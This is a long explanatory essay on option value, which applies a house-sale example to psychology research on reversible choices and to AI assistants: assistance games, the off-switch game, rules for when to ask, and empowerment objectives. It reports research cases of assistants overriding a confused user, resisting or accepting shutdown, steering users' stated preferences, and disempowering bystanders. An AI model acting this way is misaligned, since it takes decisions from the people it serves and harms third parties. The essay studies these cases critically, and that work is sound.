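Other researchers have replicated the basic result several times. In *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014), 63 German students played slot machines in imaginary casinos. In a casino whose machines supposedly never changed, students switched rooms 8.9 times when a neglected room would close and 5.5 times when it would not. Their average payment per play was no higher, so the extra switching didn't help them find better machines.

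Neth and colleagues also found this behaviour partly sensible. They told the students that one casino's machines paid less the longer a player stayed in a room and that another's paid more, though neither was true. The threat of closure increased switching most in the casino where payouts supposedly fell, which is where a player would most need other rooms. They also thought the original game was harder than it looks, because three separate doors lead players to expect the rooms to differ.

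People do give up options that are clearly worse. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) used a larger set of options, and Neth and colleagues report that players gave up inferior ones more readily when the differences were easier to see. The players were still reluctant to narrow the set to one.

*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) is the largest test, with 400 people in one online experiment and 300 in another. Players chose repeatedly among six options, and in some conditions the payments drifted over time. When payments were stable and no option could vanish, players chose one of the two best options at least 93% of the time by the end. The figure was 82% when neglected options vanished.

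The task itself could explain part of that drop, since a player may lose a good option before recognising it. Navarro and colleagues allowed for this by comparing people with a computer model of learning that had closely matched people's choices when options were permanent. When options could vanish, people chose worse than the model and kept more options, typically ending with three or four of the six, while the model ended with one or two. People kept fewer as they gained experience over three games, but never as few as the model.

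Navarro and colleagues suggest that people who know they plan badly might be sensible to keep a few more options than they can justify, because they can't work out which ones they will need. This could explain some of the behaviour in a changing environment, but not why players worked to keep doors open when they could have reopened them for free.

The owner of the house could make the same mistake. If the buyer is certain to wait for her, a binding promise to hold his offer is worth nothing, but she may still pay for one if he says the offer is about to expire. This is the opposite of the error that Henry found in planners who work with averages. Both errors can occur, because a planner working from a spreadsheet may never notice the option to wait, while a player who sees a door shrinking may think about little else.

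### Liking what one cannot change

Even a free option may leave people less content with what they choose. For *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) ran a photography course at Harvard in which each student took 12 pictures of their life there and printed two. Each student then had to give up one print. Some could swap it for the one they had kept during the next few days, while for others the choice was final.

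Gilbert and Ebert measured how much each of 25 students preferred the print they had kept, before the choice and again about three days after it. Relative to students who could still swap, those with a final choice came to prefer their print more strongly than they had at the start. The gap was about the same more than a week after the course, when nobody could swap any longer. A separate group of 30 students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they felt.

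The students knew before choosing whether their choice would be final, so those who could not swap might have chosen more carefully. A second study ruled this out. People ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home, and only then learned whether they could exchange the poster within the next month. Fifteen minutes later they ranked the posters again. The 14 people with a final choice moved their poster up by an average of 0.7 places, while the 15 who could exchange theirs did not move it significantly. As before, people asked to predict the result expected no effect.

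Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster study to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the one that allowed exchanges, and 84% thought the average student would prefer it. Most of the students therefore preferred the condition in which participants had ended up liking their posters less.

The proposed explanation is that people look for the good in what they can't change. Someone who can't return a cramped sports car may come to enjoy feeling as if she were in a space capsule, whereas someone who can still return it keeps asking whether it is too small. She has to go on considering the alternative, but she doesn't have to resist it as the diner does in the models of temptation.

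Bullens and colleagues looked for evidence of this continued comparison. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), they found that ideas connected with a decision come to mind more easily while a person can still change it. Reversible decisions also reduced working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, which partly explained why people regretted them more. In *Reversible decisions* (2013), they found that a final choice brings to mind the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one, whereas a reversible choice tends to do the opposite.

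In the photography course, students who could swap their prints reported thinking about them no more than the others did, which fits this account less well. Perhaps people keep comparing without noticing, but that would also make it hard for them to stop.

### How strong is the evidence on contentment?

*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review of this research, overstates the evidence when it says that earlier studies have unequivocally shown reversible decisions to be less satisfying. The two comparisons of actual liking in Gilbert and Ebert's paper involved 54 people in total, and both only just reached statistical significance. Groups of 12 to 15 can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about as large as the ordinary variation between people, and most effects in social psychology are less than half that size. Bullens and colleagues provide some independent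 support, but there seems to be no large replication whose plan was published in advance.

Gilbert and Ebert also left out the one student who swapped prints, along with several who replied too late. This matters for the comparison with option value because only people who change their choice benefit from being able to, so a study that excludes them measures the option's drawbacks without its benefit. The benefit was probably small here, since only one of the students who had the chance swapped, but it would be larger for a house sale that goes badly four times in ten.

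A failure to replicate a different experiment has cast some doubt on the mechanism. Cognitive dissonance theory says that people find inconsistent thoughts unpleasant and may change their attitudes to remove the inconsistency. A student who has given up a good photograph, for example, might decide that it was not so good. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the theory on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion. Some were first reminded that they were free to refuse, and others were simply told to write it. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, but opinion change did not differ significantly between the two groups.

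This result has little direct bearing on photographs or posters, because nobody in the essay task chose between two objects or had the chance to reverse a decision. People who wrote against their own opinion did shift their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, whether or not they felt free to refuse. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replication team agreed that testing a single task could not refute the whole theory. Gilbert and Ebert rely on the theory only loosely anyway. They point out that it could also have explained the opposite of what they found, since someone who keeps a print they could have swapped has, in a sense, chosen it twice.

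What the replication implies about small experiments is more worrying. The original study had ten people per group and reported an enormous effect. Sleegers and colleagues examined about a hundred earlier experiments that used the essay task and found an average of fewer than 17 people per condition. They calculated that detecting an effect of typical size would require 86. Gilbert and Ebert's groups were smaller than the average in those experiments.

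The free-choice task, in which people rate several items, choose between two of them and rate them again, resembles the poster study more closely. According to *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, researchers have raised many concerns about its validity too. One is that a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating measured badly, so the second rating may favour the chosen item even if choosing it didn't change the preference. This problem can't easily explain the poster result, because both groups chose before learning whether they could exchange, so it should have affected them equally.

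### Adding contentment to the house sale

If the effect is real, the owner may enjoy her house less while she is still wondering whether to sell it. Let *s* be the resulting loss of satisfaction in the first period. Waiting is then worth

6 − *s*

while selling now is still worth 3.2. She should sell now if *s* is more than 2.8. That limit is the Dixit–Pindyck value from the original example. If her dissatisfaction continues after she has decided, as it seemed to among the photography students, the later part counts towards the 2.8 as well.

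Commitment might also help her after a sale that goes badly. Once the house is gone, she may make friends in the new city and stop comparing it with the old one. Adapting to a mistake reduces the loss from it, just as paying to undo it does, so the limit is the same as when she could buy the house back. She should sell now if adapting would reduce her loss in the bad outcome from 12 to less than 5.

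| Case | Selling now | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.2 | 6 | Wait |
| Waiting costs 2 in satisfaction | 3.2 | 4 | Wait |
| Waiting costs 3 in satisfaction | 3.2 | 3 | Sell now |
| Adaptation cuts the bad outcome to 8 | 4.8 | 6 | Wait |
| Adaptation cuts the bad outcome to 4 | 6.4 | 6 | Sell now |
| Waiting costs 2 and the bad outcome is 8 | 4.8 | 4 | Sell now |

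Neither effect has to be large enough to settle the decision on its own, as the last row shows. But she can't tell from the experiments how large either would be, because they measured liking on scales that can't be converted into the gains and losses from a move. A small rise in people's liking for a poster is no evidence that she would get over more than half of a serious loss.

The posters were also nearly tied in people's rankings, so being able to exchange one was worth very little, and even a slight loss of satisfaction could outweigh it. The same may be true of a small protection in a large decision. The clause that let the owner withdraw from the sale within a few days was worth up to 0.64, so she should sign without it if having it would reduce her satisfaction by more than that. A year's delay that may prevent a loss of 12 is much harder to outweigh. Gilbert and Ebert accept this,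 and say that being able to change one's mind may well increase satisfaction when someone knows little about the home, job or spouse they are choosing.

The drawbacks of staying undecided might also help explain why the people in Levitt's study whose coin landed on making a change were happier six months later, though he did not test this.

### Liking a choice is not the same as choosing well

People can be content with a decision that was a mistake when they made it. In the original example, six in ten owners who sell at once get the good outcome and will probably be glad they sold. Some of the others may feel better about their outcome as they get used to it. A survey could therefore show that most early sellers were satisfied, even though waiting would have been worth nearly twice as much on average.

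Good results also distort how people judge the decision that led to them. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic experiment with 692 people and found that participants rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. A contented seller may well conclude that she was right not to wait, and advise her friends not to wait either.

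Contentment still matters. People in the two poster groups had the same kind of object, and if those with a final choice enjoyed theirs more, they were better off in at least that respect. If a person's life goes well to the extent that she is satisfied with it, the owner should count all of the improvement that commitment brings. If other things matter too, it also matters what the loss of 12 consists of. Suppose that 8 of it is money and friendships she can't replace, and 4 is regret. Adaptation can remove the regret, but she will still lack the money and the friends, even if she no longer thinks about them. The sale is then worth 4.8, and she should still wait.

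## Should an assistant ask, wait or act?

An owner who makes her own decisions can sell now or wait. An assistant that handles the sale for her can also ask what she wants. The best choice depends on whether the assistant, the owner or both are uncertain.

Either the assistant or its owner can be uncertain about what the owner values without the other being uncertain. A woman may have decided years ago to move once her children left home and never mentioned it to her assistant, in which case a question can settle the matter in a minute. Another may have told her assistant everything she knows about her wishes and still be torn, so she has no answer to give if it asks.

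### A game in which one player knows the goal

Computer scientists study the assistant's uncertainty using *assistance games*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the machine has only probabilities for it and learns more by watching the person. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn.

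In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot initially thought every θ equally likely and assumed the person had chosen as if working alone, it would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.04 and can signal that the preference is weak. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

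The person can send this signal only if they know that θ is 0.52 and not 0.7, so someone who is unsure of their own θ cannot teach it yet.

### The off switch and quasi-option value

The same researchers used this framework to ask whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the game's key assumption that the person knows U but the robot doesn't.

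A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the formula for quasi-option value, with U as the later benefit of the irreversible step and 0 as the benefit of not taking it. Like quasi-option value, the gain is never negative, and for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has a non-negative expected value. They also show that the gain equals the expected benefit of the action in the good cases or the expected harm in the bad ones, whichever is smaller. Quasi-option value is likewise the smaller of the values of a call option and a put option.

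With the early gain included, selling the house today brings 12 with probability 0.6 or −10 with probability 0.4, so an assistant that sells without asking gets 3.2 on average. If the owner knows how she would feel about the move, asking her first raises the average to 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. The increase of 4 is the expected harm that her refusal would prevent, 0.4 × 10.

The formulas match, but the information comes from different sources. The authority in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work learns from the world as time passes, so it has to delay and give up the early gain in order to learn. The assistant learns by asking the owner, who may be able to answer immediately and so still collect the early gain if she wants to sell. How good her answer is depends on her judgement.

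Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also model an adult who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Self-uncertainty can instead be greatest when much is at stake, because people get little practice at large decisions such as moving to another city.

If the owner's answers were no better than a coin toss, following them would be worth 0.5 × 7.2 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than the 3.2 from selling without asking. By the formula, the assistant should then sell a confused woman's house without consulting her, because only results count and her right to decide is left out. The game also has no option to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the only source of information in their model, and that other sources could change the machine's incentives.

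### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant can also wait, and that asking takes up *k* worth of the owner's time and attention. The table shows the average value of each choice for three kinds of owner, assuming the assistant does what is best after hearing her answer.

| Owner | Sell now | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows her mind | 3.2 | 6 | 7.2 − *k* |
| Doesn't know, but will by the next period | 3.2 | 6 | 6 − *k* |
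| Doesn't know, and waiting won't tell her | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 − *k* |

If the owner knows what she wants, asking her is worth 1.2 more than waiting, before subtracting the burden of the question. Waiting would lose her the early gain of 2 in the 60% of cases where she wants to sell.

The assistant may not know whether she knows. Let *m* be the probability that she does, and suppose that otherwise she will find out by the next period. If the assistant asks, and waits when she says she is unsure, the result is worth

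7.2*m* + 6(1 − *m*) − *k* = 6 + 1.2*m* − *k*

Asking is therefore better than waiting if *k* is less than 1.2*m*. If the units are tens of thousands of dollars, 1.2 is $12,000, so a question that takes $20 worth of her attention is worth asking if the chance that she knows the answer is greater than about 1 in 600. By this rule, an assistant should almost always ask about a house but need not ask which brand of packing tape to buy.

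Asking is worth more when waiting is risky. If the buyer has a 0.3 probability of leaving, waiting is worth 4.2 and the limit on *k* rises to 3*m*. If the buyer must have an answer tonight, the alternative to asking is to sell for 3.2, and the limit is 4*m*.

When the owner doesn't know, the assistant can't find out how the sale would turn out by asking her. Only time or a trial, such as renting in the other city, can show that. But she may be able to say whether waiting is likely to help. Suppose half of all owners know their minds and the other half would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting without asking is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 on average, while asking is worth 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.2 minus *k*. More than half of the improvement comes from owners who don't know, because the assistant learns that waiting won't help them. An assistant that hears "I'm not sure" should therefore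 ask what the owner expects to find out, and by when.

### Rules for asking in today's assistants

Several research groups have built a similar comparison into assistants based on language models. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. It then simulates the answers to each candidate question and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

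They tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending flights and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model reached a set level of confidence, but that rule ignores the stakes. Being 80% sure may be enough when guessing an animal but not when diagnosing a disease, and in these tests a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

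*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule: the assistant asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting immediately. Both methods compare asking with acting, so the assistant can wait only if a designer includes waiting among the actions. If the designer leaves it out, an assistant whose user is unsure about the house would sell for 3.2 when it could have waited for 6.

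*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a case where several tasks need the same person's attention. An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, so asking doesn't have to stop all its work. The owner's assistant could ask her about the offer and meanwhile check the contract, which would be useful whatever she decided.

Asking also matters for fairness. If an assistant sold for 1,000 owners because the average result was a gain, about 600 would gain 12 each and 400 would lose 10 each. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this problem with two groups of users whose tastes are mostly opposite. Guessing serves typical users well and others badly, so a designer who cares about inequality should have the assistant ask more questions.

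All these benefits depend on the user having an answer. Park and colleagues assume that "the user merely knows their own preferences", although in one of their examples a traveller planning a visit to an unfamiliar city doesn't know which type of visitor she is. Dong and colleagues also assume that the user has a hidden true preference, which the user's answers help reveal.

Recent work on assistance games makes the same assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), preferences can change from round to round, but the person always observes the current one. The main results also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, so the assistant's actions cannot influence those preferences.

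Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an assistant can fail even when the person knows the goal. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape and assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone, nothing the person does can stop it from building that shape. The paper's solution is for the robot to treat each placement as a deliberate signal, which can resolve its doubt in a single step, but only if the person has a goal to signal.

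### Users who are still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, a person proposes an option, the robot decides which one to use, and the person experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the proposals. Someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk is in roughly that person's position.

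A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like might repeat their most frequent choice. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person always proposes whatever has seemed best so far, this robot and the person can settle on a worse option and never leave it. A better robot makes sure the person tries every option from time to time, watches what they then prefer, and only later relies on that preference.

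They also found that someone who chooses badly alone can be easy to help. For example, a person might keep an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. This is a poor strategy by itself, because even the best option sometimes disappoints. But when every result is either good or bad, the robot can tell from each proposal whether the last result was good, and together the person and robot can do as well as an ideal learner. Similarly, the owner's assistant might learn more from how she felt each day during a month in the new city than from her considered verdict at the end.

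The comparison with the house is limited because a bad choice in a bandit problem wastes one round, while she can sell the house only once. The result supports low-stakes trials before the sale, but not selling to see what happens.

Some users don't know their preferences because they don't know what options exist. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for assistants, includes *triggered* preferences. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates can't ask for them, but may want them after seeing a shoe that has them. The assistant can't uncover this preference by asking about it, so it has to show the runner the shoe.

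In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) divide features by what a user needs to form a preference. A user can answer a question about some features, such as price, but needs examples to judge others and an explanation to judge the rest. For someone buying a home in another city, the three kinds might be the number of bedrooms, the feel of a neighbourhood and the risk of flooding, respectively.

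In one study, 25 people were asked about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. These figures don't show that the preferences would last.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models, all since superseded, with simulated shoppers who had incomplete preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to draw them out in up to five turns of conversation, the shopper got the right item only 27.6% of the time. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none gave technical explanations unprompted. When the researchers replaced one model's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

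Even these shoppers had a target item from the start and never changed their minds, so the conversation could only uncover preferences the researchers had already chosen. This setup is a better model of a person who lacks information about products than of one who is unsure what kind of life she wants.

A user may also be unable to judge what an assistant proposes. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models people as less likely to accept a proposal the further it is from what they have now, because large changes are harder to evaluate. A refusal can therefore mean that the proposal is bad or that it is too hard to evaluate. Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposal that reveals most about this difficulty is one the user will probably reject. With their illustrative numbers, the user would accept it only about 17% of the time. They tested the idea only in simulations,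 but it suggests that an assistant should not treat the owner's refusal to sell as proof that she wants to stay. She might accept a smaller step, such as a month's rental.

### What if there is no settled preference to learn?

A more basic objection is that some people lack a complete set of preferences for an assistant to discover. Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026) argues that assistance games assume human values take the form of a utility function, and that this assumption is itself a value judgement. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and loyalty have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to estimate. A machine could keep a list of options that no other option clearly beats. But when it acts, it must apply some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and Spizzirri thinks asking about every decision is impractical.

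That last point is weaker for decisions like selling a house, which most people make only a few times. The assistant also needs to know only whether this sale would be a mistake, which doesn't require a complete theory of the owner's values. The objection still applies if moving and staying are on a par, because U then has no definite sign.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show how a machine can misread a person who can't compare her options. If she is forced to choose, she may choose differently on different days, and a machine that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as irrationality. In the off-switch game, irrationality is a reason for the machine to defer less, so forcing her to choose could reduce her say. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that machines must allow for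 incomplete preferences.

Suppose the owner tells her assistant on Monday to sell the house and on Tuesday to keep it. She may have answered carelessly, in which case the assistant should ask again. She may be unsure of her wishes but likely to learn more, in which case it should wait. Or she may be choosing between two good lives, in which case it should not wait, because she would only lose the early gain. Her two answers look the same in all three cases, so the assistant has to ask why her answer changed.

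### Confident answers and leading questions

People can also give reasons for preferences they don't have. In experiments on *choice blindness*, participants choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swaps the photographs before asking for their reasons. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants in the original experiment immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons they gave for choices they had not made did not differ significantly in certainty or detail from their reasons for choices they had made.

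The experiments suggest that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone knows what they want. The comparison is imperfect, because a preference between two strangers' faces is much weaker than an attachment to a home, and anyone would notice that they had sold the wrong house. Still, the assistant might learn more by asking whether she has ever lived in the new city than by asking her to explain her answer.

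False confidence reduces the value of a question. Let *b* be the probability that an owner who doesn't know her mind says yes anyway, regardless of how the sale would turn out. The assistant then sells for an average of 3.2, when waiting would have been worth 6. Asking and following her answer is therefore better than waiting only if

*k* < 1.2*m* − 2.8(1 − *m*)*b*

If she is equally likely to know or not know what she wants, and *b* is 0.2, the limit on *k* falls from 0.6 to 0.32. If *b* is above about 0.43, the assistant should not sell just because she says yes, even if asking is free. A mistaken no is less harmful because she keeps the house and can still sell once she knows what she wants. An assistant therefore has more reason to check a yes than a no.

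Asking a question can affect *b*. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering, so asking about a preference is "itself an intervention in preference formation". They also report that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. If so, an assistant is most likely to influence the answers of users who are unsure of their own preferences.

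A single question about what people intend to do usually has a small effect on whether they do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of this effect and found an average of 0.24 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to 60%. The effect was larger for behaviour that, unlike selling a house, is easy and socially desirable. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.05 standard deviations among non-students, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 52%.

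These studies mostly compare asking with not asking. An assistant also chooses how to word a question, and may return to a subject many times. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used questions written to steer people's stated preferences between two paths. One question asked which path reflected better decision-making, and another asked which had better immediate outcomes.

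The owner's assistant could unintentionally steer her in the same way. Asking "Shall I accept before the buyer changes his mind?" draws attention to the sale she might lose, while asking "Are you ready to give up the house?" draws attention to the home she would leave. The assistant would do better to describe both outcomes and offer three answers: sell, stay, or don't know yet. If she were unsure, she could then say so, and the assistant would have reason to consider waiting or a trial.

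## Do AI systems trained to widen people's choices capture option value?

Asking the owner what she wants helps only if she has an answer. Some researchers avoid this problem by building assistants that keep a person's choices wide, whatever her goals turn out to be. These assistants don't have to calculate quasi-option value, but they may not protect it. They count the outcomes a person could bring about, while quasi-option value depends on what those outcomes are worth to her and on what she will learn.

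### Measuring choice in bits

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how well prepared an agent is for whatever it may later need to do. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed the measure in 2005. *Empowerment* is how strongly an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. If A is the action and S is the state that the agent perceives afterwards, then

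empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between action and state, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do. Engineers call the same quantity *channel capacity* and use it to measure how much data a noisy telephone line can carry. For empowerment, the actions are the message and the world is the line.

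If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An owner who keeps her house can end the next period with the house sold or unsold, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If she has already sold it, only one outcome is left, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

If the buyer has a 30% chance of leaving, an attempt to sell next period will succeed only 70% of the time, and the owner's empowerment from keeping the house falls to about 0.5 bits.

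### Side effects and assistance

Some researchers have used related measures to restrain machines. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises a machine for making states of the world harder to reach. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues published *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises a machine for changing its ability to achieve a set of extra goals. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room could incur either penalty, even if nobody had told it to be careful with vases. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that both methods measure what the machine can still do, not what a person can.

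Other researchers applied empowerment to people. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Later assistants used substitutes that were easier to compute. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the variety of final states a person could reach, and Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues did something similar in 2022. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues used *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person tends to take rather than the maximum influence the person could have.

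None of these measures depends on what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this can make an assistant seriously unhelpful. In one example, a person has three steps to reach one of four goals. The assistant can offer a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, and block the way to every goal. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the assistant can freeze the switches and open the way to all four goals. The person can then reach any goal at any step, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Because the switches give more bits, an assistant that maximises empowerment will offer them and block the goals.

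Empowerment also doesn't measure whether an action has the result the person intended. Suppose the owner's assistant sold the house when she said "stay" and kept it when she said "sell". Her words would still determine the outcome, so she would have 1 bit of empowerment. A video game player would soon notice reversed controls and adjust, but the owner would find out only after the sale.

### Finishing the predictable part

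*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

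The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution by a language model. The method cuts a solution at a random point and uses a second model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is. It then selects the longest stretch of that text whose probability is above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch. Nobody has to rate the suggestions or tell the assistant what the program is for.

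Predictable actions provide little empowerment because they carry little information. If the programmer's next line is easy to guess, writing it does little to determine where the program goes. Formally, the effective empowerment of the next step cannot exceed its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Ellis and colleagues roughly estimate this upper limit from the probability of the text and have the assistant write the parts where the estimate is low.

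Eighteen people each spent 25 minutes on a problem alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the new one and another, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use the new assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. The new assistant also interrupted less, with about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. More people found its suggestions relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

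The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Its suggestions were still almost twice as long as the new assistant's, so people may simply have preferred shorter ones. Tests with a language model in place of the programmer partly address this objection. The new method led to more correct programs than training on stretches of fixed or random length, and its success rate was nearly three times that of one such alternative. All the tests used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

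The assistant gives programmers no new options, because they could have written the same programs without it, only more slowly. The equivalent for the owner would be an assistant that fills in the forms and leaves her to sign them. That would make the decision easier to reach, but it wouldn't make keeping the decision open more valuable.

The threshold also depends on how predictable a step is, not on how much it matters. In the user study, the assistant learned to suggest text with an estimated probability as low as one in sixteen. If a model estimated a 0.6 probability that the owner would accept the buyer's offer, the suggested text could include her acceptance. In the simulated tests the threshold was about 0.8, so the assistant would have stopped before the acceptance. Neither threshold reflects whether she could undo the step. A programmer can reject a suggestion or delete it later,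 so a wrong guess does little harm, but the same rule would be dangerous in an assistant that could send the acceptance itself.

### Whose choices?

Widening one person's choices can narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated world of 25 squares. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and get a new one when they arrive. An assistant can move boxes that block the way. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as *disempowered* if it had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

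They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the level, while those that inferred goals did so in 49% to 96%. Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

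The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only at the two highest levels, where the assistants could move any box from anywhere. At the top level, where they could also freeze the bystander for three steps, the goal-inferring assistants disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts and the others in 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the others had already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

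Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did worse as a result. The people in these tests were simulated, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of assistants.

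In the house example, the buyer is the bystander. An assistant could widen the owner's choices by persuading the buyer to hold his offer open for a year, during which he could not buy another house. A calculation of the owner's quasi-option value would also leave out the buyer's loss. The authority in Arrow and Fisher's paper acted for the whole public, so its calculation included everyone who gained or lost by waiting, but a personal assistant acts for one person.

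### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham try to repair the measure by counting the goals a person could attain. Let C_g be the probability that she would attain goal g if she pursued it, marked down if it would take a long time. They then set out conditions that a measure of her power should meet. A goal she cannot reach should add nothing. A choice between two certain outcomes should give her more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Unrelated choices should add up, and no goal should count for more than another merely because of what it is. Heitzig and Potham prove that these conditions, with a few more technical ones, lead to the formula

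power = log₂ Σ (C_g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. They suggest 2.

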